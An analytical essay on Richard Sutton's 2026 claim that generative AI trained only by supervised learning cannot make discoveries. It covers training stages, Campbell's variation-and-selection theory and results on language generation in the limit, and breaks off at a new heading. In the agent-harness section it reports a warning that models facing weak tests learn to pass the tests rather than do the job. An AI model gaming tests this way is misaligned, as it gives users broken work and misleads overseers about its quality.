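# Richard Sutton's claim that generative AI cannot make novel discoveries

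## The talk and the background needed to follow it

Richard Sutton's *AI Creativity and Discovery* is a recorded talk from 2026 about whether artificial intelligence can discover things that nobody knew before. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that generative AI cannot. Generative AI models learn from a great many examples and then produce text, images, video or other output resembling them. They include large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sutton says generative models can produce something new but have no way to tell whether it is any good.

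Sutton recorded the talk for a workshop he could not attend, hosted by the SAIR Foundation. In a press release from the SAIR Foundation (2026), one of its co-founders describes the foundation as devoted to "new ways of doing science". Sutton calls generative AI a transformative technology and concedes that for summaries, factual answers and bedtime stories, it hardly matters whether a model's output is both new and good. But he calls the limitation "devastating" for science and mathematics, the subjects of the workshop.

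### How the claim spread

On 31 May 2026 Sutton posted the video and its full text on X. According to the copy of the post in traeai's *Richard Sutton Is a Genius*, he offered "a new and possibly controversial perspective" and promised to explain "the sense in which generative AI trained by supervised learning is incapable" of novel discovery. The phrase "trained by supervised learning" restricts the claim to models that learn by reproducing the outputs in a set of examples. "The sense in which" indicates that "incapable" depends on a particular idea of discovery, which Sutton explains in the talk.

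About four hours later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reposted it, calling Sutton a genius and adding that nobody had good definitions of "novel" or "discovery" before AI. By 11 June the post had drawn 676,000 views and more than a hundred comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026). The count is second-hand, and the same article wrongly adds a system called AlphaEvolve to the examples Sutton gave in the talk, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

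Retellings kept some of the qualifications and lost others. The AI-written summary on traeai's page presented the claim as a direct quotation from Sutton but started it just after "the sense in which". It also credited him with a contrast between machine recombination and human causal reasoning that he never draws in the talk. The Context's headline kept only the qualifier "supervised". The most careful headline was The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. The word "pure" matters because, as the article explains, Sutton means models that do not evaluate their own output when they run. *Can an Imitation Machine Discover* (Kim, 2026), on a developer's blog, recast the argument as one about recombination, in which imitation only rearranges what people already know and so is unlikely to yield new science. Sutton's argument is instead that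 these models lack a test of what they produce.

By July, at least one report of Sutton's view had no qualifications at all. Yicai's *经验驱动是下一代AI核心路线* (2026), a Chinese news brief whose title means that learning from experience is the core route for the next generation of AI, covered his appearance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July. It paraphrased him as saying that today's large models can only reproduce existing knowledge and cannot discover anything by themselves. Yicai was relaying another newspaper's report, so the reporters may have dropped the qualifications. But Sutton's own wording makes them easy to miss, since he says in the talk, without qualifying the sentence, that generative AI will never bring science the discoveries it needs. The Context thinks many of the commenters on Hacker News missed the second half of the talk, where he praises AI systems that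 do test what they produce.

### Sutton and his earlier arguments

Sutton has spent his career on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. He invented several of its main techniques, including temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction of future reward by comparing it with the prediction the program makes a moment later. He also co-wrote the field's standard textbook and received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. When the award was announced, he said, "There are no authorities in science" (Sutton and Linke, 2025, *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke*). By that standard, his argument about discovery should be judged on its merits rather than his reputation. He also has a stake in the outcome. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack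 to start his own AI lab* that he set up a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to build systems that learn in real time.

The talk extends a case Sutton had been making for years. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems and keep losing, in the long run, to search and learning, general methods that improve with more computing power. Many readers took the essay as an argument for ever larger language models. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that LLMs illustrate the lesson both ways, because they turned enormous amounts of computation into ability but depend on a finite stock of human writing that will eventually hold them back. In 2025 he and David Silver, a former student of his who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, wrote "Welcome to the Era of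 Experience"; Sutton (2025), in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, presented its thesis that AI will move on from human data to learning through its own interactions. He was blunter that September in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, where he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people and have no goal, so nothing makes one output right and another wrong. Patel objected that a model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because there a system can have the goal of finding the proof. The 2026 talk keeps that exception and builds on it. The new part, by his own account, is applying an older picture of discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention to modern AI.

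### Building and using a language model

Whether the argument applies to the AI systems people use depends on how developers train them. Training happens in stages, and the first and largest is supervised learning. It starts from examples that each pair an input with an output, and it adjusts the model until the model reproduces those outputs. In the textbook case, the inputs are photographs and the outputs are labels such as "cat". For a language model, the input is any stretch of a document and the output is whatever comes next. Many researchers call this self-supervised learning because nobody has to write the labels. Sutton counts it as supervised, and the difference is small for his purposes, since every step has a given answer, which is the next word in the document.

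This first stage is pre-training. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the document. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Over a whole document of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the penalty is

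L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the penalty, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if a document contains a false sentence, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that sentence. Patel replied in the interview that nobody could predict so much human text without building up a good picture of the world behind it. Sutton disagreed, saying that a system can predict what a person would say without predicting what will happen.

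To produce text, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats. Developers can adjust how often it picks less likely tokens with a setting called temperature. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it picks the less likely token one time in five. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 0.67 and 0.33, and at 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06. This randomness is why the same question can get different answers, and Sutton considers it the source of novelty in generative AI. Using the model does not ordinarily change its weights, which are set in training. A chatbot can still use what a user told it earlier in a conversation, because the earlier text is part of its input. Sutton, who thinks learning never stops, finds the fixed weights the strangest feature of the approach.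 He told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that he could not see how anyone expects expertise from a system that has stopped learning.

Developers train the base model further before releasing it. They usually begin with more supervised learning, on good example answers to sample questions, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training encourages the ones that score well. In one version, the score reflects which answers people prefer. In another, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests.

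In a simple form of RLVR, a model might attempt one problem eight times and pass twice. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each failed one 0.25 below it. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely, in proportion to those differences. This requires no example of a good solution, so the model can learn a solution that no person ever wrote down, although it must first happen to produce it. Kim describes RLVR as the standard method for training the "reasoning" models of 2026, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

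The last stage involves no training. A developer places the model inside an ordinary program that can run code, search the web or call a proof checker, and feeds the results back to the model as new input. Programmers call this program a harness, and the combination of model and harness an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an example of an agent. In the basic loop Kim describes, the model proposes several candidates, a verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best so far and includes a record of what failed in the next request.

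A small programming task illustrates the difference between these stages. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. A base model has been trained on thousands of sorting functions and will usually write a correct one. Because it samples tokens at random, it will occasionally write a faulty one, perhaps one that removes duplicates before sorting, so that the list 3, 1, 3 comes back as 1, 3. The two versions look much alike. A pure generative model, meaning one trained only on examples and run without any test of its outputs, returns whichever version it generates.

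RLVR adds a test during training. A program runs each function the model writes on lists whose correct order is known, and the version that loses the second 3 gets no reward. After many rounds, the model writes the faulty version less often. But when a user later asks for a sorting function, the model again writes one without testing it. The testing happened months earlier, and only the resulting change in the weights remains.

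In an agent, the test happens while the user waits. The harness runs the new function on 3, 1, 3, gets 1, 3, and passes the mismatch back to the model, which tries again. When a version passes, the harness keeps it. The model's weights don't change during this process, and a base model that had never been through RL could in principle fill the same role, though less reliably. The result depends on the quality of the test. If the harness had tried only the list 2, 1, the faulty function would have passed, and Kim warns that a model working against weak tests learns to satisfy the tests and neglect the job. A person can also do the testing. Sutton gives the example of someone who asks for a batch of AI pictures and picks the best. The model produces the variations, the person judges them, and Sutton is willing to call the whole process a discovery.

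Sorting a list is not a discovery, but the same arrangements apply when the task is to prove a theorem that nobody has proved, and Sutton treats those arrangements differently. In the recording he grants that developers have added things to certain LLMs that take them beyond generative AI in his sense, and says that the limitation applies to the extent that a model rests on supervised learning alone. He includes Claude Code in his list of systems that have found things both novel and good. Since the leading models of 2026 had all been through some RL, and often ran inside a harness as well, it matters which version of his claim is under discussion. An LLM that finds a new proof by working with a proof checker would refute the claim that LLMs cannot make discoveries, but would be expected if the limitation applies only to reliance on supervised learning.

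In the talk, Sutton argues that a model trained only on examples, with nothing testing its output, cannot make novel discoveries. Most headlines carried the broader claim that generative AI cannot make them.

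## The argument step by step

Sutton opens the talk with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes almost everything called generative AI, including newer methods for learning "world models", which predict how an environment will change. He then makes two arguments without separating them. The first, about outputs, is that nothing a generative model produces is both novel and good. The second, about process, is that discovery requires a kind of testing that these models lack. The first argument fails as he states it. The second is much stronger, though part of its strength comes from how he defines discovery.

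### Novel or good, but never both

Because a language model chooses each token by a random draw, Sutton reasons that its output must owe its character either to the draw or to the data. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Whatever a generative model produces comes either from its training data or from chance.
2. What comes from the data is good, because people or reality supplied it, but for the same reason it is not novel.
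3. What comes from chance is novel but not good.
4. So nothing a generative model produces is novel and good at the same time.

People usually call a novel answer to a factual question a hallucination. In fiction, where people do want something new, Sutton says nobody can tell how creative the model is being, because the internet is too big for anyone to check how close a story is to its sources. That is a fair point, but it also means nobody can have observed that the good outputs are never novel, so his conclusion has to rest on the premises alone.

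The weak premise is that data and chance are alternatives. A model draws its tokens at random from probabilities set by training, so data and chance both shape every output. Suppose someone trains a model on a million different sums of two six-digit numbers, and the model learns to add. Asked for another example, it picks two numbers at random and writes 483,912 + 207,455 = 691,367. There are 810 billion such pairs, so the odds that this one appeared in the training data are about one in 810,000. The sum is new because the model picked the numbers at random, and it is correct because the model learned addition from the data. Experiments can test whether a particular model has learned the rule or only memorised cases, but random sampling doesn't prevent it from learning the rule.

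Sutton could answer that a new sum is hardly a discovery, since the rule behind it was already in the data. This stricter meaning of "novel" excludes anything that follows from rules people already know. But every step of a valid proof follows from accepted rules, and a proof of an open conjecture is still new knowledge. Sutton can't easily disagree, because his examples of machine discovery include AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check.

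The argument that remains supports a trade-off between novelty and reliability, which is much weaker than the claim that a model can never have both. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and at each one the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the right step and 0.8 to a familiar dead end. One attempt in 125 will get all three right. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of each right step to about 0.33, so about one attempt in 27 will succeed at all three. But the higher temperature also causes more mistakes at the routine steps, where the familiar choice was correct. More novelty tends to mean less reliability, and theorists have proved results about when it must.

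Sutton's case for testing also requires that a model's outputs are sometimes both novel and good. If they never were, a person looking through a thousand AI pictures would find none worth keeping, and adding a test would achieve nothing. Sutton says that when nobody recognises the value of a novelty, it "flickers away and is lost". That loss matters only if the novelty had value. The most charitable reading is that a generative model produces good novelties by luck and can't identify them.

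### What discovery requires

Sutton contrasts generative models with systems that he thinks have found things both novel and good. AlphaGo is famous for its "Move 37", which professional players had not expected. GT Sophy drives simulated racing cars better than any person, and another system assigns cars to passengers for a ride-hailing company. He also cites AlphaFold and Claude Code, which fit the contrast less well because AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures largely from known ones and Claude Code has a language model at its centre. He says these systems all try many things, see which work and keep the best. Psychologists call this instrumental learning or operant conditioning, and computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, planning and search. Sutton finds none of the existing names satisfactory, so he calls it "discovery".

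His argument about process is then:

1. Discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention.
2. A pure generative model supplies variation, because it samples its outputs at random.
3. Supervised learning leaves the model no way to evaluate those outputs when it runs.
4. Without evaluation, the model has no basis for keeping some outputs and dropping others.
5. So a pure generative model cannot discover.

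The conclusion follows from the premises and doesn't depend on the argument about outputs. A model might write a correct proof of an open conjecture on one attempt in 125. According to the argument about process, the model still hasn't discovered the proof, because nothing has picked it out from the 124 failures.

The premise most open to doubt is that supervised learning gives a model no way to evaluate what it writes. A language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, but this is a poor guide to truth because it measures resemblance to the training data, and a popular error can score higher than an unfamiliar fact. However, the training data also include records of people checking their work. A model that imitates them might write that 17 × 24 is 398, then work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, add these to get 408, and correct itself. It has then tried an answer, tested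 it and kept the better one, using only what it learned from examples. Sutton, who denies that language models have goals, might say the model is only imitating checking, but the check still catches the error if its arithmetic is right.

A developer could also train a second model on proofs that people have marked right or wrong, then use it to choose among the proofs that the first model writes. Both models would come from supervised learning, and together they would produce varied proofs, evaluate them and retain the ones judged right. This is a problem for Sutton's statement that the ability to discover "cannot come from just supervised learning", but not for his narrower point about a model that writes one answer and stops. How well the second model would judge proofs is an empirical question, and it may do worst on the most unfamiliar ideas, where its training examples would help it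 least.

Sutton mostly rejects the idea that training is itself a process of discovery, even though it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. At each step, backpropagation calculates one change to the weights rather than trying several and choosing among them. Variation enters only at the start, when the developer sets the weights to small random numbers. As its effect wears off, the network tends to lose its "plasticity", or ability to learn new things. His research group's remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a little-used neuron to small random weights so that the variation continues. Training does include evaluation of a sort, but the penalty only measures how far each prediction is from an answer already in the training data.

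### Where the three steps come from

Sutton credits the three steps to Donald Campbell, Daniel Dennett and Gary Cziko. Campbell, an American psychologist, set out the idea in a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention" in creative thought. The National Academy of Sciences' biography *Donald T. Campbell* ranks it as his most important contribution, ahead of his influential work on research methods. The idea resembles natural selection, but the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in the slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015), traces it to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who published his version in 1855, four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

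Campbell applied the idea to everything from evolution to science. In a passage quoted in "Universal Selection Theory", a chapter of Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), he called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". He reasoned that people who go beyond what they know cannot know where they are going, so they have to try things and see what happens.

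In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, the philosopher Dennett (1975) tried to show that some such process of generating and selecting is unavoidable. The law of effect is the psychological principle that animals repeat the actions that bring them rewards. Dennett starts from the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one who makes up combinations and one who chooses among them. He asks whether this is a fact about inventors or follows from the concept of invention, and answers that any full explanation of intelligence will need something like it. A theory that explains an intelligent creature by putting an intelligent part inside it explains nothing, and selection is the only known way to get good design from parts that have no intelligence.

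To support this, Dennett treats learning as a system redesigning itself and asks where the information for the new design comes from. If it all comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites the system, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system has learned nothing, and the explanation lies in whatever produced the old design. In the remaining cases, the old design leaves the outcome open, and something arbitrary helps settle it, such as a random event inside the system or a chance input from outside. Arbitrary changes will improve a design more often than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones. Dennett concludes that all genuine learning, including invention, involves generating and testing at some level. He admits the argument is sketchy.

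The test can also take place in the mind. An animal that learns only by acting has to risk every mistake, but one that can try out a plan in its head can drop a bad plan safely. Dennett borrows Karl Popper's phrase to say that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". According to Sutton, a generative model lacks this kind of inner test when it runs.

Cziko, an educational psychologist, accepted most of Campbell's theory but found exceptions relevant to modern AI. For example, a locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and file it wherever the lock leaves a mark. The key ends up fitting, though nobody tried a range of keys and kept the best. Cziko calls this instruction rather than selection, and he counted backpropagation as an example three decades before Sutton's talk. He noted that a network trained this way can get stuck with a mediocre solution and may need to start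 again from new random weights, which reintroduces blind variation. He also noted that copying a program onto a second computer gives that computer new abilities without variation or selection; but copying only passes on what programmers have already developed by trial and error.

Cziko concludes that Campbell went too far if he meant that everything well fitted to its purpose comes directly from selection. He thinks Campbell was right about "emergent" knowledge, which is knowledge of combinations whose properties nobody could have predicted from their parts. The only way to find out which of these combinations work is to make them and test them. On this account, which is close to Sutton's position, a language model could learn a great deal by instruction and produce endless new combinations, but something would still have to test them.

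Sutton's own emphasis on evaluation goes back 25 years. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that an AI system can build up reliable knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. He mainly criticized large hand-built databases of facts, such as Cyc, in which people enter statements like "birds have wings" and the system cannot check whether they are true. People have to catch the errors, so the database can grow only as large as people can manage. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did better because it searched ahead to see whether a move led to a good position. But people had tuned the formula it used to score positions, and Deep Blue could not check that formula. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also assessed and improved its own scoring formula.

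In a companion note written the day before, Sutton (2001) gave the example of a robot that recognises chairs. If it has only a visual chair detector, people must tell it when the detector is wrong. If it can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector without their help. He warned that such tests are hard to build, because specifying everything the robot would see and feel if it picked up a book is much harder than writing down that there is a book on the table.

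These notes are in some ways more precise than the talk. In them, Sutton treats verification as something a system can have at one level and lack at another. By the same reasoning, a language model with a proof checker can test the steps of a proof but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Sutton was also stricter about human help in 2001, when he counted it as a failing if a system needed a person to check its knowledge. In the talk, he lets a person supply the evaluation and still calls the result a discovery.

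### Whether the claim is true by definition

An obvious objection to the argument about process is that its conclusion is true by definition. Sutton uses "discovery" to mean a procedure that includes evaluation, so anyone who accepts that usage must agree, before examining any model, that models without evaluation cannot discover.

Campbell faced the same charge, and Cziko concedes that some of Campbell's statements are true by definition, especially those about what going beyond existing knowledge "of necessity" involves. But he argues that Campbell's claim about all genuine increases in knowledge could be false. He quotes a defender of the theory who imagines worlds where people gain knowledge by prayer or meditation. The defender also gives a more serious alternative, the old view in British and American philosophy that the mind passively absorbs associations from experience. Campbell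 introduced his theory to oppose that view.

Passive absorption of associations is a fair description of supervised learning, so one version of Sutton's claim has real content. In that version, absorbing patterns from examples, however many, will not by itself produce new knowledge. A model trained only on examples would be evidence against this if it answered open questions correctly at the first attempt far more often than guessing could explain. Someone would still have to check the answers, and Sutton could say that the checking completed the discovery. But if nearly every answer passed, the checking would have contributed very little. Almost every scientific result goes through some selection, so the useful question is how much a result needed.

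Defenders of Campbell don't always separate the definition from the empirical claim. In the slides *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), Simonton presents the theory as both a philosophical proposition and a psychological hypothesis, and argues that each reinforces the other. A defender can then retreat to the definition whenever someone offers a counterexample. Sutton's claim carries the same risk. If a language model produces a striking result, a defender can look for some evaluation in its training, harness or user, and will usually find it. The claim is worth testing only if its defenders specify in advance what counts as evaluation.

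Marc Andreessen's complaint about missing definitions is partly right. In the copy of his post on traeai, he went on to predict that people will create many new things with AI and "never quite know what to call them". Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute over Campbell's theory had lasted half a century because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness". But workable definitions exist. Simonton's 2015 slides take three criteria from American patent law: a creative idea must be new, useful and surprising, meaning that it was not obvious beforehand.

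Sutton's argument would be stronger if he required a discovery to be surprising as well as "novel" and "good". The sum 483,912 + 207,455 = 691,367 is almost certainly new to the model and certainly correct, but it would surprise nobody who can add. This lack of surprise is a better reason to deny that the sum is a discovery than the fact that it follows from known rules, because a proof can follow from known rules and still astonish the people who know them. A model trained to predict what people write will also tend to give surprising ideas low probabilities. This is the trade-off again, and it makes such ideas rare but not impossible.

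### Blind and informed variation

Sutton requires variation to be partly blind, which serves some of the same purpose as requiring surprise. Campbell called variation "blind", which Sutton explains as uninformed, like a shot in the dark. Sutton doesn't think variation has to be completely blind, because a good scientist doesn't choose theories at random. But it can't be completely informed either, because if the scientist already knew where the answer was, finding it there would not be a discovery. In practice, he says, variation is partly informed and partly blind, and the blind part corresponds to the discovery.

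Suppose chemists want a compound that blocks a certain enzyme and have 10,000 candidates. They use established theory to rule out all but 20, then test those and find one that works. The first step cut the field by a factor of 500, but it used only what the chemists already knew. They discovered which of the 20 works, since they could not have known that beforehand. Measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, theory supplied about 9 and testing about 4.3. Sutton's remark amounts to saying that the discovery consists of the 4.3 bits from testing.

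A blind search need not be random. Simonton's slides use the example of a radar beam, which sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern but is blind because the pattern doesn't depend on where the aircraft are. A search can also become less blind as it goes on. Cziko compares a thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card with someone looking for the amount of fertiliser that gives the best crop. The thief learns nothing from a wrong code about which of the other 9,999 is right, whereas the grower can see from a harvest whether more fertiliser helps or hurts, so the search for the best amount is only slightly blind after the first guess.

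The standard objection from creativity research is that skilled people don't behave like the thief. An experienced mathematician goes straight to a few promising approaches and never considers most of what a beginner might try. If creative thought is guided this way, calling it blind seems wrong.

Simonton deals with this by treating blindness as a matter of degree. He rates an idea on three scales from 0 to 1: the probability p that the person would come up with it, its eventual usefulness u, and the person's prior knowledge v of that usefulness. A simple score for creativity is then (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). A standard method that everyone expects to work might have p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 1, which gives a score of 0. An unusual idea that unexpectedly works, with p = 0.1, u = 1 and v = 0.1, scores 0.81. On this measure, an expert who knows that an approach will work is competent but not creative.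 This fits Sutton's view well, but it again makes the link between blindness and creativity partly true by definition.

Another reply is that experts do make informed guesses, but the information came from earlier trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web essay that follows Campbell, says that people facing a practical problem usually have some idea of what will work because they remember earlier trial and error. Dennett similarly argues that however good a generator's suggestions are, it owes its selectivity to earlier generating and testing, either in the person's own life or in the evolution of the species. He adds that nobody can tell by inspection whether a stroke of genius is a new invention or the late effect of much earlier ones. He raises this question about Einstein and thinks that little depends on the answer.

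This reply defends Campbell's theory but somewhat weakens Sutton's argument. If earlier testing explains why an expert's guesses are good, it can also explain why a language model's are. The text the model learned from includes centuries of results that people tested and kept. A pure generative model therefore benefits from a great deal of past evaluation, even though it does none when it runs. Sutton could answer that other people did that evaluation and that it covers only what they thought to test. But most of an expert's knowledge also comes from other people's tests. The clearer difference is that the expert keeps testing, and so can find out that a new idea is wrong even when nothing in the existing record would show it.

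Gabora (2013), a psychologist who studies creativity, also objects to the selection step. When an artist makes a series of sketches, each one changes the standards by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches aren't rivals that can be judged by one fixed test. She uses Picasso's *Guernica* to explore how far selection can explain a masterpiece. Appealing to earlier trial and error doesn't meet this objection. The objection matters less for Sutton's favourite cases, since a proof checker applies the same rules to every attempt, than for the early stages of a scientific theory, when researchers are still working out what the theory should explain.

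### When a person does the choosing

Sutton concedes that a person's choice can complete a discovery, but he reserves full autonomy for systems that have an explicit goal and can measure their own success against it. Some of his examples of such goals, such as reaching checkmate or completing a proof, are very clear. Another, finding the theory that better explains the data, is less clear because scientists can disagree about which theory does. The Decoder considers it an open question how far the approach can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

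The concession greatly weakens the broad claim that generative AI cannot make discoveries. Scientists routinely check one another's ideas, and nobody would publish a model's proof without verification. By Sutton's own standard, when a mathematician asks a pure generative model for a proof and confirms that it is correct, both have taken part in a discovery. Human theorists also often depend on others to test their ideas. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and experimenters did not find it until 2012.

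How much credit the model deserves depends on how much work the person has to do. Valéry thought genius lay mainly with the person who chooses. Dennett disagrees, because some people who produce ideas "seldom offer poor suggestions" and leave their partners little to do except agree. Others produce mostly rubbish and need a strict editor. A person who picks one picture out of 16 supplies four bits of selection, and the model does the rest.

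If a proof comes out right once in 125 attempts, the person who picks out the correct one supplies only about seven bits of information, but doing so may take a lot of work. If a mathematician needs a week to check each attempt, checking all 125 would take nearly two and a half years. A computer that could check each one in a minute would finish in just over two hours.

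## What theory says about learning from examples alone

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that, in a simplified setting, a learner can produce correct outputs that were not among its examples, even if it receives only correct examples and never finds out whether its own outputs are right. Sutton's argument about outputs implies that this is impossible, and the learner's conditions are close to his description of a pure generative model.

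### A game with only correct examples

In this theory, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all correct proofs in a formal system. The game starts with a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinite. An opponent secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each new example, the learner outputs a string. It can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but not whether it belongs to K. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, every string it outputs belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples.

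Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Earlier work studied a similar game in which the learner must name K rather than produce strings from it. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that this is impossible even for some very simple families of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists make it possible, and few do.

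Producing new members of a sequence can be easier than identifying the sequence. Suppose every candidate is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that continues upwards forever, and some also continue downwards forever. After seeing 7 and 12, the learner can safely output 17, 22 and 27, because every candidate that contains 7 and 12 also contains those. But it may never identify the sequence. The opponent can list 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses that the sequence starts at 0, then reveal −1 and continue until the learner guesses that it starts at −1, then reveal −2, and so on. The learner has to make each of these guesses eventually, or it would fail in the cases where the guess was right. So it keeps changing its answer forever, while the opponent lists all the whole numbers, including the negative ones.

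In that example, two numbers are enough to make many others certain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a case where nothing unseen is ever certain. Each candidate is now an evenly spaced sequence plus a finite set of stray numbers, so everything the learner has seen could be strays. The learner can still win by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and continuing with the same gap. If they are 40 and 47, it outputs 54. Its outputs may be wrong for a long time, but because there are finitely many strays, the two largest numbers eventually both come from the sequence, and every output from then on is correct. The learner therefore does more than deduce what its examples imply.

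### How the proof works

One natural approach is to assume that K is L₁ until an example contradicts it, then move on to L₂, and so on. This fails when a language listed before K contains all of K and other strings too. No example from K will contradict the larger language, so the learner gets stuck on it and may output wrong strings forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution is to prefer smaller languages. They call a candidate "critical" if it fits every example so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the one before. K eventually becomes critical and stays that way, because the opponent must at some point reveal a string that rules out each earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K. At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates and outputs an unseen string from the last critical one. Once K is among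 the critical candidates, the last one is either K or a language inside K, so the output is correct.

Suppose there are four candidates, in this order: all positive whole numbers, multiples of 3, even numbers and multiples of 4. K is the even numbers, and the learner considers all four from the start. The opponent reveals 12, which fits every candidate. The multiples of 3 are the last critical candidate, because neither the even numbers nor the multiples of 4 lie inside them. The learner therefore outputs 3, which is wrong because it is odd. The opponent then reveals 8, which rules out the multiples of 3. Now the multiples of 4 are the last critical candidate, because they lie inside the even numbers, which lie inside the whole numbers. The learner picks the multiples of 4 and outputs 4, which is correct because it is even, although the learner has picked the wrong language.

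The algorithm tests candidate languages only against the examples it was given, much as supervised learning does, keeping those that fit and dropping the rest. Nothing tests its outputs. So in principle a learner can become reliably right about unseen strings without the step that Sutton thinks generative models lack. But it cannot detect when it has become reliable, so it could not indicate which of its outputs to trust.

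### The price in breadth

The algorithm stays correct by always choosing the smallest critical language, but this may limit its output to sparser and sparser subsets of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and asked how much breadth a learner must give up to keep its output valid.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, set the strictest standard, under which the learner must eventually be able to produce every unseen string in K and nothing outside it. They proved that no model that writes one token at a time can meet this standard on any list where naming K is impossible, which covers most lists of interest. This is because if a generator could produce exactly the strings in K, another program could identify K by comparing the generator's possible outputs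 with the candidates. The proof also covers a model that calls a code interpreter between tokens. Their *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the result to every kind of generator and showed that letting the learner miss a finite number of strings makes the task only slightly easier. The task remains impossible even for regular languages, the simple patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognise.

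Full breadth without errors becomes possible for every countable list if the learner also receives examples of strings outside K, marked as wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for giving language models human feedback after pre-training. It is also the best support in this branch of theory for Sutton's emphasis on evaluation, because correct examples alone, however many, don't make this possible for every list. But it doesn't show that supervised learning is the obstacle, since supervised learning can also use examples marked right or wrong.

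Missing part of a language matters less if the learner still covers a good share of it. One measure of coverage is the fraction of the first n strings of K, listed in a fixed order, that the learner ever outputs, as n grows. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) that a learner can always guarantee a fraction of at least one-eighth in the long run. They raised this to one-half later that year in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). One-half is also the most a learner could guarantee if it knew K from the start, because the opponent can reveal about half the strings before the learner reaches them.

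The same paper covers a situation closer to real training data, where the examples leave out much of what is true. The opponent may reveal only part of K, as long as that part is infinite. The learner can still eventually produce only correct strings, and it doesn't have to stay within the part it is shown. If the opponent reveals a third of K, the learner can cover at least a sixth of K.

A learner can have good average coverage and still leave large gaps. It could skip a thousand strings in a row after the first million and barely change the overall fraction. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei measured coverage region by region. They found that for some lists, any learner that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they arranged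 strings in two or more dimensions, roughly as language models do when they represent text as lists of numbers. There may then be no single best learner, because covering one possible K well can mean covering another badly. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), tolerating mistakes does not always help either, because for some lists a learner gains no breadth however many invalid strings it is allowed to output.

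A true statement that looks nothing like the training examples could easily fall into one of these holes, which would be bad for discovery. But the theorems prove only that for some lists, every learner has holes, not that the holes contain important truths.

### Valid strings and valuable ones

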